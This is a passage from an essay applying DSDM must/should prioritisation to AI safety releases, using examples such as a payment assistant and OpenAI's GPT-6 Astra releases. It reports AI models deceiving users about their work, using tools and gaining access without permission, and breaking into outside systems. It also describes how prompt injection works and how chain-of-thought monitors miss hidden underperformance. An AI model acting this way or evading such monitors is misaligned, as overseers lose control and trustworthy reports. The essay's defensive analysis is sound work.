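| 18 person-days | 0% | 1.3%, or 26.9% if efforts are correlated |

Removing one feature saved five items because of the fourth line of the choice problem. The team could instead have saved 12 person-days by cutting only safeguards (the screen and the caps), but the assistant would then have made payments without them. The plan would lose the improvement from removing the feature if the company filled the 30 freed person-days with a new must-have feature.

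Miranda's *Time boxing planning* (2011) describes an older, simpler test that doesn't need a simulation. The team gives each item a normal estimate and a safe estimate, with the safe one long enough for all but a few really bad cases. The team accepts musts only while their safe estimates together fit in the time available. In a worked example on AgileConnection, a project has 120 hours for development. Seven items fit at their safe estimates and need 71 hours at their normal estimates, which leaves 49 hours in reserve.

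For the 15 remaining musts, this test allows a safe estimate of at most 10 person-days each. At 12 person-days each, they would need 180 and the plan would fail, even though the simulation gives it a 98.9 per cent chance of success. The simulation gives a more favourable result because it assumes that the bad cases won't all happen together. Adding up the safe estimates allows for that possibility, so it is the better test whenever overruns could have a common cause.

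A team can't adopt all of the 2011 method, however. The method moves an item that doesn't fit into a lower category, as happened to the sponsor's fourth choice in the example. That is reasonable for a report or a search function, but a safeguard is just as necessary if it takes a long time to build. When the safety musts don't fit the time and people available, the company has to change the release or the date.

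### Where safety work breaks the assumptions

The payment assistant's new odds are based on the assumptions that the musts are all the same size, that they overrun mostly for separate reasons, and that none can take more than three times its estimate. All of these assumptions can be false for safety work.

Many safety requirements depend on the same model. If the final version arrives two weeks late, every test of it starts late too. If further training changes how the model responds to hidden instructions, the team may have to repeat tests the assistant has already passed. Safeguards can also share a weakness. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and traces all four attacks to the same flaw. A team that had listed defences against those attacks as four separate musts, each with its own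 estimate, could have found all four estimates wrong at once.

Asking more people for estimates helps less when they tend to make the same errors. For example, four engineers who all assume that a filter will stop hidden instructions will all underestimate the work if it doesn't. In *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) simulated four sources of effort estimates and combined them, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. When the sources' errors were independent, the combined estimate had a 42 per cent smaller average error than the best single source. When the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the gain shrank to 4.4 per cent, and at 0.8 the combined estimate was worse than the best source.

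The upper limit of three times the estimate is also too low for some projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects. The median project cost almost exactly what its owners had estimated, which is better than Miranda's cautious scenario. But projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average, because a minority cost far more than estimated. One small job with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. According to the curve that best fits the data, about 40 per cent of projects that reached at least twice their estimate went on to reach at least four times.

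These are costs of whole projects, so they don't give the odds for a single requirement, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues' explanation still applies. They suggest that a fault in one component forces changes in connected components, which then disturb others. Their simulation of this process produced the same pattern of rare, extreme overruns. Miranda describes the cautious scenario as a worst case because changing some of its assumptions would improve the odds, but removing the upper limit would make them worse.

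One hard requirement can also use up all the spare time. Suppose the 15 musts still need 90 person-days, but 30 of those are for making the assistant resist hidden instructions. If that work takes three times its estimate, it uses all 60 spare person-days, and every other must has to finish on time.

### Requirements that nobody knows how to meet

An estimate of 30 person-days assumes that the team will eventually succeed, but for some safety requirements, nobody knows a method that works.

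Hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, are the clearest case. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C compares them with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Programmers largely solved that problem by making the database treat commands and data differently. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fully fix prompt injection.

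OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) takes much the same view from the developer's side, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and predicting years of further work. In June 2026, a researcher from the software security group OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In December, the head of a company that supplies an AI agent platform told Constantin that no vendor could honestly promise to catch every attack (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). Vendors have an obvious interest in lowering expectations, but here the government's specialists agree with them.

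If the team writes "the assistant never obeys a hidden instruction" as a must, it can't honestly estimate the effort required. Someone will enter 6 person-days just to fill in the spreadsheet, and the total will look as sound as before. In the choice problem, the third line then requires the team to include the item, but the second line has no real value for its effort, so nobody can tell whether the plan is possible.

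Extra time helps less with such an item than with ordinary work. Suppose each attempt at a defence takes 10 person-days and has a one in three chance of success. The 60 spare person-days allow six attempts, and if these are independent, the chance that all six fail is about 9 per cent. But if the attempts share a mistaken idea, they may all fail for the same reason.

The team's chance of delivering all the musts also can't exceed its chance of delivering the least certain one, however much slack there is elsewhere. If the team has a 70 per cent chance of finding a defence that meets the criterion, and a 98.9 per cent chance of fitting everything else in, its chance of delivering all the musts is about 69 per cent.

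This makes the payment assistant's improved odds less impressive. Dropping payments removed the need for two safeguards that ordinary programmers know how to build. The must on hidden instructions remained, because the assistant still reads strangers' emails and could leak private messages.

### Investigating early and preparing a fallback

A defender of DSDM would answer that the method doesn't require anyone to promise a solution to an unsolved problem. The team can investigate the doubtful musts before it fixes the date, and can restate a must so that meeting it no longer depends on a breakthrough.

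Early investigation turns some unknowns into estimates, which are far more useful in the first month than in the last. During Foundations, the team could spend 10 person-days attacking a rough version of the assistant. If it follows 0.6 per cent of the hidden instructions, a limit of 0.5 per cent looks achievable. If it follows 20 per cent, the team knows not to promise a date for that design.

For the same reason, the team should start with any must that nobody is sure how to meet. Ihsine and Ihsine test a rule that instead starts with the items offering the most value for their effort and risk. The rule is good for delivering value early, but it moves risky items towards the end. Since the team has to deliver all the musts, it gains little by finishing the easy ones first.

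A fallback design replaces a demand on the model with a limit on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends building systems so that an attack does limited damage even when it succeeds, much as a company caps the refunds a customer service employee can give. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) goes further and recommends that once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, but agents with deliberately narrow abilities can offer meaningful resistance.

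Some evidence suggests that this works for payments. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed thousands of attacks, written by people trying to win prize money, against 14 models acting as payment agents. When only the model could stop them, a small number of transfers went to recipients the rules didn't allow. When a fixed program checked each transfer against the rules before carrying it out, none did, and permitted payments still went through. Uchibeke's company makes the kind of check the benchmark tests. The result applies only to payments in a simulated bank with correctly written rules, and gives no evidence about leaks of private data.

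Models still need this kind of support when they handle money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three models completed 79 tasks without a payment or budget error, but nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once. Most of the successful traps were repeat charges or prices above the seller's own list, which an ordinary program could often catch by comparing the numbers.

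To protect private messages, the team could block the assistant from sending anything to an outside address once it has read a stranger's email, unless the customer sees the text and agrees. OpenAI describes a similar control in ChatGPT, which detects when the assistant is about to pass on something it learned in the conversation, then asks the user or blocks the transfer. Programmers can estimate how long such a control would take to build, and they can test it. But it makes the assistant slower and less useful, and customers may approve a transfer without reading the text.

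A fallback also uses some of the budget. If it needs two more items of 6 person-days each, the assistant without payments has 17 musts instead of 15, and they take up 68 per cent of the budget. When items may double in effort, Miranda's simulation gives a 34 per cent chance of delivering 17 musts, compared with 98.9 per cent for 15. The team therefore can't put off the choice by building both the ambitious defence and the fallback. It should investigate first, set an early date for choosing between them, and remove the one it rejects from the list.

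### What a fixed date can promise

A team can promise the musts by a fixed date with good odds if it knows how to do the work, has enough of the right people and keeps the musts to about 60 per cent of the effort. The approval screen and the caps are work of this kind. The promise could still fail, so the team should state the assumptions behind it. For the 15 remaining musts, if items may take twice their estimates, the chance of failure is one in 90 when the causes of overruns are independent, but one in four when they are shared.

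When a must depends on an unsolved problem, the team can commit to finding out by a set date whether it has been met, but not to meeting it by then. In January, for example, the team can promise to attack the complete assistant, measure how often it obeys hidden instructions, and tell the safety lead by 1 March whether the result meets the criterion. The company can still announce 1 March as the day it will decide on the release, and give customers a firm launch date once the doubtful musts have passed.

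Some products have neither a known solution nor an acceptable fallback. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. In that case, the company has no basis for setting a release date.

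## Choosing what to give up when a must is not met

Suppose the payment assistant reaches 1 March with one must unmet. The company has already taken payments out of the release to fit the musts into the schedule, and the team has dropped all the shoulds and coulds. The outside attackers report that the assistant obeys 2 per cent of hidden instructions, above the agreed limit of 0.5 per cent.

The company can drop the capability that creates the requirement, restrict who uses the assistant or how much it does on its own, add a compensating control, move the date, or cancel the release. It should consider these options in roughly this order, because each later option tends to give up more of what the company set out to deliver.

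### Scope before the date

The DSDM Consortium advises teams to always consider revising the scope before extending a deadline. It reasons that a solution without its less important features usually still provides most of the benefit, while late delivery can undermine the whole case for a project, especially when there is a market opportunity or a legal deadline.

That reasoning doesn't apply to a missing must, because a must is never one of the less important features. Under the Agile Business Consortium's night-before question, a missing must stops the deployment even if everyone is ready to launch.

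The two rules are compatible. Cutting scope helps with an unmet must only if the smaller release no longer needs that requirement. If no such cut exists, the team has to break DSDM's principle "Deliver on time" to keep "Never compromise quality". The company then has to set a new date or cancel the release.

### What each concession costs

Dropping the capability is the cleanest solution when it works. A hidden instruction can make the assistant leak a private message only if the assistant can send it out. If the company removes web browsing and outgoing email, the assistant can still read and summarise a customer's mail but can't leak it. An attacker could still make it write a false summary, so the safety lead would need to set a new limit for that lesser harm. The company also has to ask whether anyone would want the reduced product. An assistant that can't look up a tariff may be useless,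 in which case removing the capability amounts to cancelling the release.

Restricting who can use a system works best when the danger comes from its users. A company worried about criminals can give a hacking tool only to security teams it has checked. The payment assistant's customers are the potential victims, so restricting their number only limits the total damage. If an attacker sends one malicious email to each of 5,000 customers, an assistant that obeys 2 per cent of such emails will do so about 100 times. That is the same total as for 20,000 customers at 0.5 per cent, but each of the 5,000 faces four times the agreed risk, so the must is still unmet. A trial among the company's own staff, using mailboxes with no private messages, would avoid this problem.

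Restricting autonomy means the assistant does less on its own. For instance, it could suggest web pages and leave the customer to open them. This helps against both attackers and the model's own mistakes, but it also takes away much of the reason for having an assistant.

The company could keep more of the product by adding a compensating control, such as the fallback it considered earlier, in which the customer has to approve anything the assistant sends out after it reads a stranger's email. Without that control, 2 per cent of hidden instructions end in a leak. Customers would have to spot and refuse at least 75 per cent of those leaks to bring the rate down to the old limit of 0.5 per cent, and the team can't know whether they will until it has watched real customers use the product. The safety lead would also have to rewrite the criterion to count leaks instead of obeyed instructions,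 and give a reason based on the risk.

The Agile Business Consortium suggests comparing the cost of a workaround with the cost of meeting the requirement, including any delay and the extra expense of doing the work later. For a safety requirement, the company should also count the harm that the workaround would let through. A control invented in the last week before release is usually cheap, but the company will usually have done little testing of how much harm it lets through.

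Moving the date keeps the whole product and the whole requirement, but it helps only if the extra time will solve the problem. Suppose the team has cut the rate from 4 per cent to 2 per cent in the past three weeks. At that pace, it needs two more halvings, or six weeks, to reach 0.5 per cent. If the rate has stayed at 2 per cent through three different attempts to lower it, the team has no grounds for announcing a date in April. Customers also go without the product in the meantime, which matters more for a tool that finds security flaws than for one that compares electricity tariffs.

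Anthropic has made a broader argument against delay. It once committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than it could control, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to the policy text quoted by Axios, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. The strength of this argument depends on how close competitors are and how careful they are. It is weak for the payment assistant, because a rival's unsafe assistant doesn't make this one's customers any safer.

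Cancelling makes sense when the fault is so fundamental that repairing it would cost more than starting again, or when a better version is already on the way. The money already spent is not a reason to continue, because the company can't recover it by releasing a product that fails.

### GPT-6 Astra, from July to September 2026

OpenAI used several of these options for GPT-6 Astra, and its announcements make it possible to follow them by date.

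| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | After its models broke into Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Time |
| 7 August | It said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and paused internal Astra work that lacked stricter controls | Time, because the required level of safety had risen |
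| 18 August | It reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold, and that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing it covered | Time and cost |
| 1 September | It designated Astra Critical, judged the safeguards sufficient and kept the most advanced cyber functions for a group of testers | Scope for most users |
| 3 September | It released Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow within days | Audience, for a short time |

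OpenAI changed its schedule first and its scope later, whereas DSDM changes scope first. It had a good reason, because part of the danger was inside the company, where restrictions on customers could not have reduced it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened, so the company also had to get better at detecting such attacks.

The pause was selective. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Freezing everything would also have stopped the research OpenAI needed in order to restart. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

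It is hard to say how much this delayed Astra. It was released 27 days after the 7 August announcement, but OpenAI had not published a planned date, so an outsider can't separate the safety delay from the time the launch would have taken anyway. The longest pause may not have delayed this release at all. OpenAI explained on 1 September that the larger training runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

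Once OpenAI was satisfied with its internal controls, it dealt with much of the remaining danger from malicious users by cutting scope. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could have Astra review code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Trusted users in its Daybreak programme would get the more advanced functions later. The model still had the ability to create exploits, and OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep most users from reaching it, so the cut was only as reliable as those safeguards.

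The order of access on 3 September was a much smaller concession. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". A few days of use by a small group can reveal an obvious fault, but that is too short a time to reveal one that appears once in a million uses.

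OpenAI also accepted lower quality for users, though not weaker protection. It expected the safeguards to disrupt work more at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A user of ChatGPT or of the coding tool Codex might have to review the action before Astra continued, while a task running through a developer's own software would stop.

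OpenAI in effect ranked stronger protection above fewer false alarms. A strict DSDM team could not have done this if it had agreed a limit on false alarms beforehand, as the team building the cyberattack classifier did. It would have had to meet both limits or cut something else. OpenAI's ranking is sensible when a missed attack can do far more harm than an interrupted task. A team that expects to make the same choice should write the ranking down at the start, perhaps as a must level and a should level for false alarms, so that people who depend on uninterrupted work know they may be interrupted more often.

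### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Zeff of the Wall Street Journal, who first reported this in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two respects and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", continuing with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be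 unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants model development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users.

Because of these failings, the milder concessions would have done little good. The model's main improvement was acting without help, so a version that had to stop and ask at every step would have offered customers little new. Choosing trustworthy users wouldn't have helped much either, because the deception came from the model. A compensating control was more promising, since an ordinary program can block a tool that the user hasn't approved. But people supervising an agent rely partly on its reports of its work, and this model's reports were sometimes false.

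That left delaying the release or cancelling it. OpenAI chose to put its effort into the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Cancelling also did unusually little harm, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and customers could go on using it. The decision may have caused some embarrassment, but less than it could have. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company could have announced the model at its developer conference on 29 September, the day after the news came out.

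A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). For customers, then, the cancellation was much like waiting several more weeks for a different model. A company that releases models this often gives up little by skipping one, and a team should consider that before it spends months rescuing a release.

The comparison with the predecessor also suggests a useful acceptance criterion: a new model must not be more deceptive or more likely to exceed its instructions than the one it replaces. This avoids having to decide how much deception is acceptable in the abstract. However, the older model may not have been safe enough, and a more capable model can do more harm with the same rate of misbehaviour. A model that exceeds its instructions in one task in 1,000 is a bigger problem if it can now reach a company's payroll. The criterion is therefore a minimum, to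 use alongside a fixed limit.

### One model for two audiences

Anthropic regularly limits the audience for its releases. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

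The company had done the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and, as *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. By November this was hardly an emergency measure. Each version had its own musts. A product that anyone can use must block help with dangerous biology, but the same block would defeat the purpose of a product for researchers who study dangerous viruses to find treatments.

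Splitting a release by audience gives up less when the split is planned than when it is decided late, because the company can build the application process in advance, decide what evidence applicants have to provide, and test each version with the safeguards it will have. A team that first considers restricting its audience in the last week will probably admit whichever customers it already knows.

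The split depends on two further musts, which are to check applicants well and to protect their accounts, since a criminal who steals a researcher's password gets the researcher's access. More important, the two products share one model, so someone who defeats Fable's safeguards may get much of what Mythos would have offered, without applying. Anthropic therefore can't accept weaker safeguards on Fable just because it restricts Mythos to selected organisations. The restriction does let the company make Fable's safeguards stricter, because people with a legitimate need for the blocked functions can apply for Mythos. At the June launch, Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the public version.

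The arrangement also disadvantages people outside both groups. A small charity with one part-time technician may need to find the flaws in its website as badly as a bank does, but it's less likely to have the time or credentials to apply, and that won't make criminals attack it any less.

### When a release can't be recalled

All these companies kept their models on their own computers, so they could change the safeguards or withdraw access after release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a directive from the US Commerce Department.

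A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can download them and run copies elsewhere. In July 2025, OpenAI was due to publish a model's weights the following week, having already postponed the release once. It postponed the release again, without setting a new date, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the chief executive's explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

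Most of the milder concessions depend on keeping control of the model. A company can't restrict who uses published weights, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on. It can't rely on monitoring or classifiers, because users run the model themselves and can leave out those safeguards. It can try to train a dangerous ability out of the model, but a skilled user may be able to train it back in. If a must still isn't met, the company can only delay the release, cancel it, or offer the model as a hosted service without publishing the weights.

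Delay had a drawback here too. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a large model, Kimi K2. A competitor's release doesn't change how much danger OpenAI's model would add, which is what the tests were meant to find out. But it can make waiting look pointless, since users will have an open model anyway.

OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025, less than a month later, as gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Its researchers had first retrained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might. Even this version did not reach the company's High threshold. This is the right kind of test for weights that cannot be recalled, because the model has to be safe even after someone removes the safeguards that a hosted model can rely on.

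Whether a model is hosted or released as weights affects the priorities as well as the concessions. A team with a hosted product can sometimes justify leaving a requirement as a should because it could add the safeguard next month. If the weights are published, a safeguard added next month won't apply to the copies people already have, so a requirement that protects against misuse of those copies has to be a must at release.

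### Who judged the musts

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions within days of each other about whether to pause work. OpenAI had paused some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic maintained its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Models from both companies had recently gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, although Anthropic's had done so after someone accidentally gave them internet access.

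Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but each had written its own musts and decided for itself whether it had met them. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also welcomed the pause, and argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Under her approach, the standard is fixed and the date can vary, but that leaves open who decides when labs have taken enough time.

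In the same announcement that described the pauses, OpenAI also said it would change its Preparedness Framework, the policy it was applying. The changes it described would add requirements, such as stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so there is no sign that it was lowering the standard to let Astra through. Still, a company that can rewrite a must while a model is waiting to meet it should expect outsiders to ask whether it is weakening the requirement.

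The companies have answers to this criticism. Anthropic says its commitment to scaling AI safely hasn't changed, and that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after reaching them, and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities. A White House official confirmed that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. Shared standards would answer much of the criticism if someone other than the developer also checked compliance, but the proposal isn't binding yet.

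The companies were also not entirely free to decide. In the summer of 2026, the US government issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that such a limited release was "not our preferred long term model". Government officials can impose a must that a company would not have chosen, but the company can't plan for one imposed just before a launch.

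OpenAI's decisions on the two Astra models went against its immediate commercial interest, which is some evidence that it treated its musts as binding. But the evidence is one-sided, because a company that stops a release usually has to explain why, and reporters write about it. If a company quietly lowered a requirement and released the model on time, outsiders would see only an ordinary launch.

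## Releasing with lesser safety requirements still open

A company that has met every must can release on time with some shoulds and coulds still open. These are easy to forget, because the deadline that kept people working on them has passed and the team has usually moved on to the next model.

The DSDM Consortium assumes that nobody builds anything perfectly the first time, so a DSDM team expects some requirements to be unmet at each delivery. At the end of an increment, the team reprioritises all the unmet requirements for the next one. A Could Have may drop to a Won't Have because nobody has missed it, and a Should Have may become a Must Have because the product is about to change. For example, an approval screen that works with screen-reading software may be a Should Have while blind customers can approve payments by phone, but it becomes a Must Have if the company plans to close the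 phone line in the next increment.

This rule works well for features, but a team using it may not look at the list again for months. Customers would be exposed all that time if a safeguard were missing, rather than just inconvenienced as they would be by a missing feature. DSDM sets no limit on how long a requirement can stay open. Aviation sets such a limit, and software security has a good way of deciding which gaps may stay open at all.

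### How airlines fly with broken equipment

In the United States, an aircraft may fly only if it matches its approved design and is in a safe condition, so in principle one broken landing light could ground it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows exceptions through the minimum equipment list (MEL), which sets out the items that may be out of order at take-off. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains to airlines how to write and use one.

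Long before anything breaks, a board of specialists draws up a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline bases its own list on it. The airline's list can be stricter than the master list but not looser, and the FAA must approve it. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work. To add an item, the applicant has to explain what would take over its function, how much extra work the crew would have and what the next most critical failure would be.

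When a pilot finds a fault before departure, the airline records it and checks the list. If the broken item isn't on the list, a mechanic has to repair it before take-off. If it is, the airline can defer the repair, but only after carrying out any listed procedures, such as making the broken part safe, and adjusting the flight to meet any listed conditions. For example, an aircraft with broken de-icing equipment may still fly a route with no icing. The FAA doesn't accept vague conditions like "as required by" the regulations, so the airline has to write down the actual limit, such as staying below 24,000 feet.

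The airline then has a fixed time to make the repair:

| Category | Time allowed for the repair | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | The FAA |
| B | 3 calendar days | The airline once, then the FAA |
| C | 10 calendar days | The airline once, then the FAA |
| D | 120 calendar days | The FAA |

An airline that records a category B fault on 26 January has until midnight at the end of 29 January to fix it, because the day of discovery doesn't count. The airline can extend the deadline itself by up to the original period, but should tell the FAA within 24 hours. The FAA can take this privilege away from an airline that abuses it.

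These rules apply right up to take-off. If something fails while the aircraft is taxiing, the airline has to repair the item or formally defer it before the aircraft can take off. An AI team that discovers a gap an hour before launch should also fix it or formally defer it, since a gap that nobody has written down by launch may never get onto the list.

A mechanic replacing a landing light knows how to do it and how long it takes, but a team may have no working version of a deferred AI safeguard. An expiry date for the deferral is therefore weak assurance that the work will be finished by then. It is more useful as the date when some or all use of the system must stop until the safeguard is in place, just as an aircraft may not fly after the repair period until someone has made the repair.

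### Deciding in advance which flaws block a release

Microsoft's "bug bar" addresses people's tendency to judge a flaw more leniently when they find it just before a launch. Under the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's process for building secure software, a team sets the bar near the start of a project. The bar defines severity levels, normally critical, important, moderate and low, by what an attacker could do. For instance, a flaw that lets an anonymous attacker run programs on a server over the internet is critical. The team then decides which levels block a release, such as critical and important.

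When testers find a flaw, the team looks up its severity and compares it with the bar. The team must fix any flaw that reaches the bar before release, but it can log a lesser one and deal with it later. Microsoft advises teams never to relax the bar once they have set it. If the team and its security adviser can't agree at the final review, the team has to meet the requirement or take the dispute to senior executives.

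An AI company could set a similar bar for the payment assistant. Any flaw that lets the assistant move money without the customer's approval would block the release, but a flaw that makes it misread a tariff would not. The team would agree on these classes of flaw before it had any results, so that a wish to defend the results couldn't influence the choice.

The bug bar rates each flaw on its own, so it can rate a flaw as moderate even though attackers could combine it with others in a critical attack. OpenAI reports that in testing, GPT-6 Astra chained together several flaws it had found in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

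### What to write in a deferral record

The two precedents suggest six entries for a deferral record. The bug bar determines whether the requirement can be left open. The minimum equipment list supplies the conditions, the time limit and the idea that particular people are responsible for meeting the requirement later.

Suppose the company later releases the payment assistant with payments included. It has met every must, but the automatic screening for fraud, a should, isn't ready. The record might look like this:

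| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Software screens payments for signs of fraud (should) |
| Evidence of the gap | A trial version caught 30 of 50 staged thefts, and the agreed mark is 45 |
| Compensating control | Payments to new payees stop at £100 a day per customer and £50,000 a day in total |
| Owner | The head of payments, by name |
| Expiry date | 30 days after release, when payments to new payees switch off unless the safety lead grants one extension of up to 30 days |
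| Finding that triggers withdrawal | More than £10,000 of confirmed thefts in a week, or any payment that exceeds a cap |

The expiry date matters because the harm grows with time. On the earlier figures, working screening would stop 45 thefts a week. Without it, the company can expect about 190 more thefts in 30 days, costing up to £19,000 at £100 each. In the worst case, the caps would allow £1.5 million in thefts over the same period. The safety lead can compare both figures with the harm from delaying the release, which is much harder when a deferral has no end date.

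The last entry, the withdrawal trigger, is the hardest to get right because it is useless if the company needs the missing safeguard to detect it. Without screening, the company learns about thefts mainly from customers, some of whom won't check their accounts for weeks. The number of confirmed thefts could therefore stay low simply because nobody has noticed them yet. To get reports sooner, the company might ask customers to confirm each new payee again the following day.

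Could-have requirements need less oversight, so a team could keep them on a short list with an owner and a review date. Airlines similarly run a separate programme for non-essential equipment and furnishings, which have no effect on safe flight. The team should first check that each requirement on its list has no effect on safety in this release.

### Why deferrals have to be judged together

A set of deferrals can be unreasonable even if each one is reasonable by itself. In the earlier example, three layers of defence each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, but if one layer is deferred, one in 100 gets past the remaining two.

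Now suppose each layer has a different owner, and all three ask to defer their layer. Each owner can truthfully say that the other two layers stop 99 per cent of attacks. If the safety lead reads the requests separately and approves all three for that reason, the system will be released with none of the layers in place.

The sum also depends heavily on independence. Suppose some attacks use a disguise that fools every layer, while each layer still misses 10 per cent of attacks overall. The share of attacks that succeed is then:

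| Layers in place | Layers fail independently | 1% of attacks fool every layer | 5% of attacks fool every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Two | 1.0% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a 5 per cent shared weakness, about 50 times as many attacks get past the three layers as would if the layers failed independently. Removing one layer then raises the attack success rate only from 5.0 to 5.3 per cent. A team that measured this might rightly conclude that deferring the layer adds little risk, but it should be more worried about why the layer was adding so little protection.

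Companies can try to make the layers fail for different reasons. For biological risks, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from the classifiers that check its answers, so that their mistakes are less likely to coincide, though separate training can't guarantee that.

The FAA expects airlines to assess deferred repairs together. Supervisors review how many are open on each aircraft, and staff have to consider how the faults might interact with each other and with a further failure during the flight. An AI team can do the equivalent before release by switching off every deferred safeguard at once, attacking the complete system and checking the results against the Must Have requirements. It should then repeat the test with one more safeguard disabled.

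### GPT-6 Astra and weaker monitoring

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company treated this much like an unmet Should Have, as a real weakness that didn't have to stop the release, though it didn't use that term.

OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought, mainly because the model wrote shorter and less informative reasoning. It also concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to do badly in a test. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so misbehaviour that needs long written reasoning should still be visible.

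OpenAI gave two main reasons for going ahead. Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company extended its internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model with tools, which takes significant computing power. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious. Because it runs alongside the model, a harmful action can happen before it responds, and in some products it can raise an alert but not pause the work.

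Monitoring a model's actions is a sensible compensating control because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Monitors with access to Astra's actions caught far more sabotage than those with access only to its reasoning. Monitoring actions helps less when harmful behaviour looks like an honest mistake, as deliberate underperformance does.

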